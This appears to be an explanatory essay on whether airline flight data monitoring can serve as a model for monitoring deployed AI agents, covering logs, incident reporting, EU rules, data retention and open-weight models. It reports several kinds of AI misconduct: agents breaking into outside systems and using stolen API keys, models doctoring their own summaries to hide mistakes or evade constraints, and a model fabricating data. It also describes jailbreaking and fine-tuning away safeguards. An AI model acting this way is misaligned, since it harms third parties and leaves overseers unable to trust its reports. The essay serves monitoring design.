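# Flight data monitoring as a model for monitoring deployed AI systems: where it fails and what could replace it

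## How flight data monitoring works, and why it is proposed for AI

Flight data monitoring is the routine recording and analysis of data from ordinary flights to find and correct risks before they cause an accident. It is called flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) in the United States and flight data analysis in Australian and international rules. The airline copies the aircraft's sensor data, runs it through software that compares the values with preset limits, and has a small team review any values outside them. When the same kind of event recurs at one airport or on one type of aircraft, the airline changes its training, its procedures or sometimes its equipment.

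The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set out how to run such a programme in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004). Programmes are voluntary for American airlines, which need the FAA's approval only if they want protection from enforcement action based on their own data. By 2026, 57 operators had a programme and four more were waiting for approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a statement prepared for the White House budget office. Australia makes monitoring compulsory for operators of certain aircraft, as its regulator, CASA, explains in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025).

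Since 2025, several people in aviation and the AI industry have proposed flight data monitoring, or something close to it, as a model for monitoring AI systems already in public use. How well it transfers depends on the exact steps by which sensor readings from an aircraft lead to changes in pilot training.

### One flight, from sensor to correction

Suppose an airliner makes a two-hour flight and descends rather steeply at the end. Throughout the flight, sensors measure airspeed, altitude, roll angle, engine performance, flap position and much else. Each measurable variable is called a parameter. Data buses carry the readings to an acquisition unit, which puts them into a set format, and a quick access recorder stores them. This recorder is designed to make the data easy to get off the aircraft and need not survive a crash. According to the FAA, some of these recorders could already hold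 over 2,000 parameters in 2004. Most parameters are sampled once a second, so 2,000 of them would produce about 14 million values on a two-hour flight.

Retrieving flight data was tedious for a long time. A mechanic removed a disk or memory card during scheduled maintenance, every 3 to 20 days, and someone mailed it. Newer aircraft send the data over a secure wireless link when they are near the gate, and some analyse the data in flight and send the relevant part by satellite.

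The ground software then has to decode the raw binary data, using a map of which bits hold which parameter. The map differs between aircraft models and variants. CASA says this is one of the more difficult parts of setting up a programme, and an expensive one for airlines with mixed fleets. Once the software has converted the bits into feet, knots and degrees, it can test the values.

One of the FAA's examples is a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute on approach. A jet flying the usual three-degree slope at 140 knots descends about 740 feet per minute, so the limit leaves some room for ordinary variation. The airliner in this case reached 1,200, so the software flags it. A recorded value that passes a preset limit is called an exceedance, and the condition the software looks for is called an event. An airline's full list of events for one aircraft type is called an event set.

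According to CASA, most trigger rules combine a value with a flight mode, an aircraft configuration or a load condition. A descent of 1,200 feet a minute is unremarkable at cruising height, so a rule that flags it must first establish that the aircraft is on approach. Rules can also vary by airport, because some airports have aircraft approach on a steeper path to reduce noise for the people below.

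Events also have levels of severity. In the FAA's example, the software might count every bank angle beyond 45 degrees to track trends, while one of 60 degrees or more might lead the monitoring team to investigate in detail or contact the crew. Each airline sets these thresholds based on its manuals, its training and its own assessment of risk.

The next step is validation, which checks that a flagged event was a real departure from normal. Some events are flagged because of bad sensors or faulty recordings, and others because of readings that are accurate but misleading. For example, a large deviation from the localizer, the radio beam that marks a runway's centreline for landing aircraft, is usually a bad sign. But where two runways lie side by side, pilots may fly the approach to one and then shift across to land on the other, a manoeuvre known as a sidestep. The deviation is large and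 real, but nothing went wrong, so the monitoring team, which includes experienced pilots, has to discard the event.

The FAA warned airlines that validation tends to take much longer than they expect, and that they would have to keep adjusting the event set after the first flights. It suggested starting with about 15 to 25 aircraft from one fleet, and allowing three to six months between the first recorded data and the official start.

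If the steep approach passes validation, it is added to the others. The FAA rated aggregate data above detailed data from any single flight for finding the root causes of systemic problems. An analyst might take the maximum rate of descent below 2,000 feet on each flight and average it by airport and by fleet. If every type of aircraft descends fast at one airport, the cause is probably the airport or how controllers bring traffic in. If only one type does, the cause is more likely to be the aircraft or how the airline trains pilots to fly it.

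Correction can mean inspecting the aircraft immediately, if it may have been overstressed, or changing training, procedures or equipment design. *Case Studies of Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Programs*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, describes a flight department that reviewed its data on aircraft below the glidepath and adopted a safer landing technique. The airline then monitors the same figures to see whether the change worked. CASA also asks whether the fix has removed the risk or moved it to another part of the operation. If the event keeps recurring after the fix, the FAA expects the operator to reconsider the cause.

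### Exceedances, and what ordinary flights look like

Exceedance analysis covers only flights that exceeded a limit, while statistical analysis, as the FAA calls it, uses data from every flight. At fixed points in each flight, the software records routine operational measurements, such as the highest airspeed on final approach. The average and spread of these measurements over thousands of flights show what is normal for that fleet.

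Some invented numbers show why an airline would want both. Say the fastest descent on each approach to some airport averages 750 feet a minute, with a standard deviation of 60, and that values follow a normal curve. About one flight in 65,000 would pass the limit of 1,000. Now let the average creep up to 800. The rate of exceedances rises to about one in 2,300, a large jump, but an airline that lands there ten times a day would still see only one or two in a year and could easily put them down to chance. The average, measured on every flight, gives the change away within a month. (Real values have fatter tails than a normal curve, which alters the figures and leaves the argument standing.)

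CASA calls such trends precursors, and an operator can spot them before any value reaches its trigger. Routine measurements also help to interpret a single bad event. After a tail-scrape on landing, the airline can compare the flight with the rest of the fleet. If the landing differed only slightly from hundreds of others, the airline needs to change the technique rather than attribute the scrape to one pilot's mistake.

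CASA warns that pilots who know the monitored limits may start flying to stay within them, and drift from standard procedures as a result. Its remedy is to build a buffer into each limit, wide enough that minor deviations are ignored and crews can fly the procedure without thinking about the software.

### The gatekeeper

Flight data can show that an aircraft rolled to 60 degrees without showing why. Perhaps the crew was avoiding another aircraft, or had flown into the wake of a larger one. Someone has to ask the crew, and pilots will not talk freely to a manager who could dismiss them.

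Airlines solve this with a gatekeeper. Early in processing, the software hides any information that could identify the crew. The gatekeeper, a member of the monitoring team and typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, has a secure way to restore the link between an event and a crew, but only for a limited time. Nobody may follow up with an individual pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot. In CASA's version, a contact person hears the crew's account, gives advice and may suggest retraining, on a non-punitive basis.

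CASA allows exceptions to confidentiality for gross negligence, recklessness, wilful misconduct and repeated conduct of the same kind, and it wants the procedure for identifying a crew in such cases settled in advance. It reports that such cases are very rare. The law protects the arrangement in both countries, but the daily work depends on one trusted colleague.

### Crash recorders and crew reports

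Public discussion often confuses flight data monitoring with two other sources of safety information. The better known is the flight data recorder, the crash-protected box that regulators require and investigators read after an accident to reconstruct what happened. Flight data monitoring may use data from the same box, but the airline's own team reads it every week, when nothing much has happened.

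Voluntary crew reports, unlike recorded flight data, contain what people noticed. Bryan Burns of the Air Charter Safety Foundation told NBAA that in the US Aviation Safety Action Program, an event review committee investigates each report and decides on corrective action without discipline. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system. A crew can report confusion in the cockpit that no sensor registered, but it can also miss things or leave them out. Routine monitoring makes up for that by recording every flight.

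The sources work best together. In CASA's example of a heavy landing, the crew's report gives the context, the exceedance shows how hard the landing was, and the engineers' report describes the effect on the aircraft.

### Who draws the comparison with AI

In the AI industry, the developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer puts the model into a product or uses it in its own work, and may be the same company. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, passes on its actions and can record them.

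At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Justin Boitano, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told the news site Axios that the harness, "which has visibility into everything the agent is doing, is the flight recorder". He was promoting the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft scheme for sharing reports of security incidents involving AI agents, which a coalition including Nvidia had just released for comment. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* traced the proposal to incidents in which agents escaped controlled security tests and entered other organisations' real systems, and to the lack of any standard way to report such failures.

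Boitano's comparison fits the harness, because a good harness records an agent's actions in order. But he wanted security experts to have access to the recorders "when these accidents happen", which is how crash recorders are used. He also named NASA's reporting system, which collects accounts from people, as the model for SAFE. Neither part of the comparison involves anyone reading agents' records when nothing has gone wrong.

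In September 2026, Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, drew on a different part of aviation, its investigations. He told Singapore's *Straits Times* that under international rules, investigators look for what happened and how to prevent it, and do not assign blame. "That learning culture is particularly relevant to AI," he said in the article, *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He also recommended rigorous testing before deployment and urged the industry not to wait for a catastrophe. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had said that month that AI may eventually need a safety regime like that of civil aviation. These remarks concern investigation, testing and regulation, and Shahidi did not propose monitoring routine use in his.

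Of these, James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, comes closest to it in his 2025 essay *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*. He describes how analysts go through data from every flight and can spot approaches growing riskier, through excess speed or poor alignment, before an accident happens. AI companies, he argues, work on safety separately and mostly react after a mistake. He suggests a button on every AI interface for reporting bad results, and a body that would collect and analyse the data AI systems generate "much like we see in aviation". He does not propose an event set for an AI system, or say who would hold the records or who could question whoever was involved.

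Flight data monitoring is an appealing model because flying is so safe. Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on an American airline below 1 in 98 million. It is unclear how much of that safety comes from flight data monitoring, since cockpit warning systems, standard procedures, accident investigation and crew reports all improved over the same century. When the FAA recommended FOQA in 2004, it said the program had "significant potential" to reduce an accident rate that was already low. The case for copying the method rests more on its logic, which is to catch dangerous trends before they lead to a crash, than on any measured effect.

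### What the method relies on

That logic holds for airliners because of several conditions that designers of airline programmes can take for granted. An AI programme that borrows the method has to secure each condition or find a substitute for it.

Instruments can measure an aircraft's physical state, and sixty degrees of bank means the same thing on every flight at every airline. The FAA told carriers that the quality of a monitoring programme would depend directly on the number of parameters available, and that the programme could detect only events that the recorded data covered. An AI agent's record consists largely of text and commands, and no sensor measures how misleading a reply was.

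Flight data monitoring also relies on limits that already exist. Its trigger rules come from performance curves, operating procedures, engine makers' data and approach criteria, all written for other purposes. An airline knows what a proper approach looks like because it trains pilots to fly one. Alan Tan, a specialist in aviation law at the National University of Singapore, pointed to a deeper difficulty for AI when he told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, while there is little agreement on how far AI should put safety first. People who disagree about that will have trouble agreeing on which events to monitor.

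Flight data monitoring also requires that accidents have precursors that appear in the data. Running off a runway or flying into the ground tends to follow events a recorder can pick up, such as a late descent or a fast approach, and these events happen many times without harm for each time they end badly. Some disasters have no such precursors. In 2026, according to NDTV's *flydubai Scare Renews Debate Over Cockpit Video Recorders*, a pilot stabbed his colleague and the Boeing 737 fell more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. It is hard to think of a trend in earlier flights that would have warned the airline. How useful routine monitoring of AI agents could be depends largely on whether their failures are more like the first kind of accident or more like the stabbing.

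A fourth condition is that one operator holds the records, which is so common in aviation that the guidance hardly discusses it. The same airline employs the crew, runs the aircraft, reads the data and can quickly change the procedure. CASA says the airline stays accountable even when it contracts out the analysis. With AI, the developer may be the only party able to change the model, while a deployer holds the records of what the model did. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to run may never receive any records.

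Finally, crews have to trust the people who read the data. CASA calls that trust the foundation of a successful programme, and the FAA calls the agreement with the pilots crucial. When the FAA invited comments on its FOQA paperwork in early 2026, the only response, from the Air Line Pilots Association, was supportive. Yet pilots' unions have resisted cockpit video for years over privacy and possible misuse, and in August 2025 a panel of FAA and industry experts advised against requiring it. Pilots accept close monitoring when they have helped to write the terms and a colleague controls access to their identities. The people whose words appear in an AI system's records are mostly its users, who have no union or gatekeeper and have not negotiated any terms.

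## What a record of an AI system contains

The airline detected the steep approach from numerical data. Every value in a flight recording has a unit, a sampling rate and a known accuracy, and the data map shows which bits hold it. US rules set the minimum parameters a crash recorder must record, and airlines can add more. The FAA advises airlines to check the data before relying on it by looking for implausible values, comparing the quick access recorder's readings with the crash recorder's, and comparing both with what people on board observed during the flight. An airline can find a faulty sensor this way because it has several independent sources for the same physical fact.

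Suppose a building firm uses an AI agent to chase unpaid invoices, and an employee asks it to email customers whose payments are more than 60 days late. The log starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the firm or its software supplier. It then records the employee's message, the model's name and version, and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. Next come the agent's query to the accounts database, the eleven rows the harness returns, and the eleven emails the agent drafts. A well-designed harness also stores the agent's permissions (it may read the accounts but not change them) and any human approvals, such as the employee's click at 10.42 that let the emails go out. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and the log may include that too.

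| | Flight recording | Log of one agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Airspeed, roll angle, flap position and up to 2,000 or so other parameters | Prompts, messages, model version, settings, tool calls and results, permissions, approvals, sometimes reasoning |
| Timing | Fixed rate, mostly once a second | An entry whenever something happens |
| Form | Numbers with units | Mostly text, code and commands |
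| Error | Known for each sensor | Exact wording, with no guarantee that it is true |
| Author | Instruments | The harness, the user, outside tools and the model itself |
| Missing | What the crew saw and intended | Who the user is, what they did with the answer, whether it was right |

AI logs have no common layout yet. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would define one for agent conversation records (ACRs). The format covers session details, messages, tool calls, reasoning and system events, and includes a digital signature so that a reader can detect later tampering. It has to accommodate several existing agent products that arrange their records differently, and airlines with mixed fleets face a similar problem.

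### Text in place of measurements

In one respect the agent's log is the better record. An airline's gatekeeper has to ring the captain to learn why an aircraft rolled. The agent's log contains the request that set it going, every command it issued through the harness and often a stated reason. Nothing is lost between samples, since the harness handles each action as it happens. (What a command went on to do on somebody else's machine is another matter. The log holds only what came back.)

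An investigator can also often replay the task by giving the same model the same inputs and tool results, whereas nobody can refly a flight. However, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, that a model's behaviour can differ subtly or even vastly under the same input conditions. A replay may therefore produce a different email from the one the customer received, and an investigator would need many replays to learn how likely the original was.

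The larger difficulty is that somebody has to judge what the text means. Suppose one of the eleven emails tells a customer he owes £4,200 when he paid last week. The sentence is grammatical and polite, and it has the same form as the ten correct ones. To catch the error, a reviewer needs the bank statement, which the agent never opened and the log does not include. Flight software, by contrast, can get the context it needs from other parameters in the same recording.

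Part of the log also comes from the system under examination, which, unlike an altimeter, may have an incentive to falsify what it records. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, several of which concern false or doctored text. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that rewrote the summaries it used to continue its own work, to get round its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to cover up mistakes. Another model failed to retrieve some earnings figures, made them up, and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to consult. OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often such misbehaviour happens.

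Even so, they bear on how to build a log. In the earnings case, the model's answer described a successful lookup, but the log entries for its tool calls would have shown that the lookups failed. The harness writes those entries as it carries out each command, so they come closest to an instrument reading, provided the agent cannot access the file that holds them. A programme should therefore label every entry with its author and treat a model's summary of its own work like a crew report, which gives useful context but needs checking. A digital signature on the summary does not remove the need for checking, because it only proves that nobody has altered the summary since the model wrote it.

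The log may contain an account name without showing whether the user is a lawyer, a child or three colleagues sharing a password. It usually doesn't show what the person did with the answer, or any harm that followed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that there is a further gap when people and AI systems work together. Current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but according to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from human oversight that was only a formality. When the employee clicked at 10.42, for example, the log recorded that she approved eleven emails but not whether she had read them.

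### The evidence SAFE would have members keep

A harness's designers largely decide what it records. SAFE, the draft incident-reporting scheme, would set a common list, but only for incidents. According to TinyFish (2026), a company that sells software for AI agents, members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence after a reportable event. Seven appear in TinyFish's and Axios's accounts of the draft: prompts, traces (the ordered record of an agent's steps), tool calls, agent identities, permissions, credentials and human approvals.

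It is easiest to see what these are for when something has gone wrong. Suppose the invoice agent comes across a customer's password in an old email and uses it to log in to the customer's accounting system, to check whether payment is on its way. The prompt shows that nobody asked for this. The trace shows at which step the agent left its task, and the tool calls show the login and the files it opened. The identity entry establishes which of the firm's agents did it, the permissions that it had no authority over outside systems, and the credentials whose password it was. The approvals show whether an employee waved it through. An investigator with all seven could reconstruct the intrusion fairly well. (The firm would be wise to store a reference to the password and not the password itself, or the evidence file becomes the next thing to steal.)

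Under the draft, members must report an agent's unauthorised access to a third party's system even if the agent believed it was in a simulation: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." This is a sensible rule for records of this kind, because the harness can log whether a login happened, whereas the evidence for an agent's intentions is largely text that the agent wrote.

The list is seriously limited as a basis for routine monitoring because preservation starts with an incident. The draft does include certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says these would be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. But a firm that keeps full records only of incidents and near misses has data on exceedances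 but no averages. It could not tell whether its agents try an unfamiliar login once in a hundred tasks or once in a million, or whether the rate is rising.

TinyFish raises a different objection, that a list of required evidence also determines which incidents an institution can recognize, because an event that leaves none of the listed traces will never come up. The same is true in aviation, where the available parameters limit which events can be detected. Aviation addressed this by adding parameters over the years, and SAFE's list could grow in the same way.

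The list is not currently binding. In early September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, the coalition behind SAFE, still listed the draft as a request for comments on its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance.

### Logging duties in the European Union

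Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* and the provisions it refers to, the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The Act defines these purposes but, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The American rules for crash recorders, by contrast, list the parameters. The Act's one exception, which has caused some confusion, is for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition against a watch list. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance notes, gives four minimum contents for the logs: the start and end of each use,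 the reference database, the input that led to a search, and the people who oversaw the result. These requirements apply only to remote biometric identification, so a firm that copied them for a recruitment tool would record a lot about searches but miss most of what matters for that tool.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different one. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market. For a recruitment tool, that is usually the software company rather than the developer of the underlying model.

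These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed them with a few days to spare. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
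- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

Most uses of a general-purpose model will fall outside both groups. The building firm's invoice agent would probably not be subject to any logging requirement. If the firm used the same model to sort job applications, Article 12 would apply from December 2027.

Six months is also rather short. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reported that the earliest case in OpenAI's September 2026 reports dated from the previous October. A company that kept its logs for the legal minimum could have deleted the evidence in April. The problem is worse for trend analysis, because nobody can see a rate creep up over a year with only six months of data. A programme can still track trends by keeping counts and summary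 measurements for much longer than the conversations themselves, which is easier to reconcile with data protection law than keeping the conversations for as long.

### Gaps in practice

On an airliner, one acquisition unit gathers the readings and one recorder stores them. The records of the invoice agent's afternoon are spread across at least five systems: the harness, the accounts database, the email service, the login system, and the developer's servers, which may keep their own copy of each request. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an open problem in monitoring. Unless every system stores the same task number, someone has to match the entries by time, and the systems' clocks may differ.

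In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company, asks what would happen if an agent had gone rogue yesterday: "how much of the forensic evidence SAFE asks for could you actually produce?" Mitiga sells tools for producing this evidence, but a firm can test itself for free by picking one harmless task from last week and trying to assemble all seven kinds of evidence for it. SAFE's draft would allow four business days for a first report.

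Records of an AI system can be hard to search because there is so much data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company reviewed 50 petabytes of data, using AI to flag material for people to examine. At two bytes a value, the two-hour flight with 2,000 parameters takes up about 29 megabytes, so 50 petabytes would hold about 1.7 billion such flights.

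That review found that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. OpenAI identified the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. The case points to a gap in what websites can record, because they often cannot tell that a visitor is an AI agent, let alone whose. An airliner has a registration number and a transponder that transmits a code to controllers, but a site's log of an agent's visit may hold only a network address, a time and perhaps an account name. Outsiders do sometimes work out who was responsible. For example, OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had reported it publicly.

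One response is to give agents their own identities. SecurityBrief US reports that the login company Okta is working on reference designs for agent identity and access, based on a protocol called Cross App Access. Such schemes should help with agents that sign in as they are supposed to. They would do much less about the model in OpenAI's earnings case, which searched for exposed API keys (the passwords that programs use) and used them without authorisation. To the service that accepted the keys, the agent would have looked like their rightful owner. Only the developer's own logs reliably showed who was using the keys, and a site owner has no access to those logs.

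The last gap is in identifying the model. An airline knows which aircraft produced each recording, but the FAA still warns that a modified data map or a missed software update can corrupt the analysis. An AI log normally includes a model version, but this may be only a product name, which can stay the same while the developer retrains the model, changes its hidden instructions or adjusts the filters around it. If complaints about wrong invoices then double in March, the building firm cannot tell whether its customers changed, its employees started asking for different things, or it has been using a different model since February. The log needs an identifier that changes whenever the model, instructions or filters do, and for a hosted model only the developer can supply one. Without it, a deployer can send the same few hundred test requests every night and compare the distribution of answers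 with the previous week's. This will reveal many of the larger updates, but not what the developer changed.

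## When the developer never receives the records: open weights and third-party deployers

Suppose the building firm sends its test requests every night, and one morning in March the answers change. The company that sold the firm its invoice agent can see which other customers have complained. A cloud provider may hold the text of the requests. The developer knows what it changed in February but may have no record of what the agent did.

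How much a developer can see depends on how its model reached the user.

### Who holds the records on each route

An AI developer sees most, and comes closest to the position of an airline, when people use its own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It runs the model, manages the account and usually keeps the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company retains inputs and outputs on its consumer plans across its web, desktop and mobile apps.

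A business that uses a model in its own software usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days, according to its developer documentation as of early November 2026. The logs can contain prompts, replies and the results of automatic checks. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

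Even within those 30 days, the developer has only some of the records. For the invoice agent, it would have the eleven rows from the accounts database, because the harness passes them to the model, and the text of the eleven emails. It would not have the employee's approval click or the reply from the customer who had already paid his £4,200.

Some customers will not let OpenAI keep their data for even 30 days. OpenAI offers zero data retention only to customers it has approved, and keeps none of their prompts or replies after processing a request. These customers take on responsibility for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Even for these customers, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

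OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the company's safety checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, although some serious risks show only across several. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. A single attempt may look like an ordinary refused request. Under zero retention, the developer can still look for what flight data monitoring calls exceedances, but it cannot track trends unless it keeps a tally of what the checks found.

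Both companies revised their terms in 2026 as their models became more capable. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform, which ruled out zero retention. Many regulated firms found this difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a firm has to notify its own customers and update contracts when another company starts holding its data, and that strict rules govern who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

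In September Anthropic loosened its data retention requirement, but by less than the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention for all six Fable and Mythos models it lists. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention on the three Fable models for their own internal applications while Anthropic brings in a replacement.

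That replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the logs in a cloud account they control. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials, and sends flags to the customer's own staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also lets customers keep the data on their own infrastructure, but it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying prompts or replies, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

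Under Anthropic's arrangement, a bank is like an airline that keeps its own flight data and rents the analysis software, except that the bank cannot retrain Claude as an airline can retrain its pilots. If the bank's reviewers find that the model keeps trying passwords it isn't authorized to use, Anthropic may learn of it only if the bank reports it, and the announcement mentions no duty to do so. OpenAI would at least learn that something had happened, though it might struggle to work out what without the text.

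OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. It may then keep encrypted logs that its staff can read only if the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep any content its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their clouds. Anthropic's rules for Fable and Mythos apply on all three, while its other models remain under whatever terms the customer agreed. Anthropic stated in its June terms that retained data would stay in Amazon's cloud for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, and in Google's cloud for Google's customers. These terms have already changed once since June, so a firm that cares where its logs are should get their location in writing from its cloud provider.

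When the building firm uses a product built on an API, its software supplier calls the model, perhaps through one account for all its customers. To the developer, the traffic of 300 builders may then look like that of one busy company. The developer does not know how its model is being used unless the deployer monitors use and passes the information on. Rao and colleagues heard about this problem at NIST's workshops and found it in the literature. Deployers cannot see everything either. OpenAI warns that outside tool servers keep data under their own policies, and employees may take work questions to personal accounts, where the employer has no logs.

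A developer can publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Someone who does this does not have to send records to anyone. A company that hosts the model and sells access to it could keep full logs, but the developer would not normally receive them. Users also alter open models by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples), compressing them or merging two into one, and the developer may never learn that a particular altered copy exists.

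| Route | What the developer can see | Who else may hold records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Conversations and accounts | The user |
| API, ordinary terms | Prompts, replies and check results, typically for about a month | The deployer |
| API, zero retention | Each request as it passes, and perhaps a safety signal | The deployer |
| Cloud reseller | Depends on the model and the reseller's terms | The cloud company and the deployer |
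| Product built on an API | The product's combined traffic, seldom who its users are | The product's maker and its business customers |
| Downloaded open weights | Nothing after the download | Whoever runs the model |
| Altered copies | Nothing, and sometimes not even that the copy exists | Whoever runs the copy |

### How much use goes unseen

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat the difficulty of tracking how open-weight models spread as a risk in its own right. They report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had more than 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face in late 2025.

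Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches the model afresh every hour adds about 720 downloads a month, while a company that downloads it once and serves a million people adds one. Copies that people pass to each other add none. If one in a thousand of a month's 3 million downloads led to a running system that answered ten requests a day, those systems would answer 30,000 requests a day in total. If one in a hundred did, and each system answered a thousand requests a day, the same downloads would account for 30 million.

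How much API traffic goes unseen is also unclear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention terms give no figure for the share of traffic under zero retention. Anthropic's account of whom it consulted suggests that large organisations doing sensitive work want zero retention. The conversations covered a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as globally systemically important.

Developers therefore can't assume that the traffic they see is representative of the rest. The users they have trouble seeing include banks with their own compliance staff and people who downloaded an open model because a hosted one refused their requests. Suppose a developer sees 70% of all use and finds one harmful event in every 10,000 tasks. If the rate in the other 30% is ten times higher, the overall rate is 3.7 in 10,000, and the developer can't see about four in five harmful events. If the unseen rate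 is ten times lower, the overall rate is 0.73 in 10,000. An airline would have the same difficulty if it monitored only the flights whose captains had agreed to it.

### Why a fix does not reach downloaded copies

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators then found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

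Published weights are files, and the developer cannot correct a copy that someone has already downloaded. The developer can publish a better version and take down the old one, and many users will switch, particularly if the fault was hurting them. But if the fault is that the old version helps with things the new one refuses, some users will want that help and will keep the old file or get it from someone else.

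The developer also cannot rely on safeguards it shipped with the model. Filters that check inputs and outputs are separate programs, which users can switch off. Safeguards trained into the weights are a little more durable. When outside teams attacked such defences by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Even if a defence held for thousands of steps, an attacker might break it with a few minutes of computing and tens of dollars. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

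### What an open-weight developer can still do

Corrections issued after release reach only the users who choose to adopt them, so the developer has to do most of the safety work beforehand. Besides checking whether the model refuses harmful requests, the developer can run a tampering test, in which its own staff fine-tune the model to do harm, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing this before release.

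Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This seems to work better than trying to remove the knowledge later, at least for whole scientific fields. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, although an attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. However thorough the filtering, a model can still answer questions about a subject if someone gives it a textbook.

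Staged release is the closest an open-weight developer can get to flight data monitoring. The developer first offers the model through its own API or to a limited group, keeps the logs, and studies how people use it before publishing the weights. An event set from this period would at least be based on real use, but it could miss uses that people want to hide, because they can wait and download the weights.

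After release, the developer can watch hosting sites for derivative models. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests can show whether two models were trained independently. But charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models, and thousands of new models may arrive in a day. The methods also struggle with copies that combine several parents. A developer could instead build a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning or compression can make it undetectable. At best, these methods produce something like an aircraft register, which lists the copies that exist and where they came from but not how anyone uses them.

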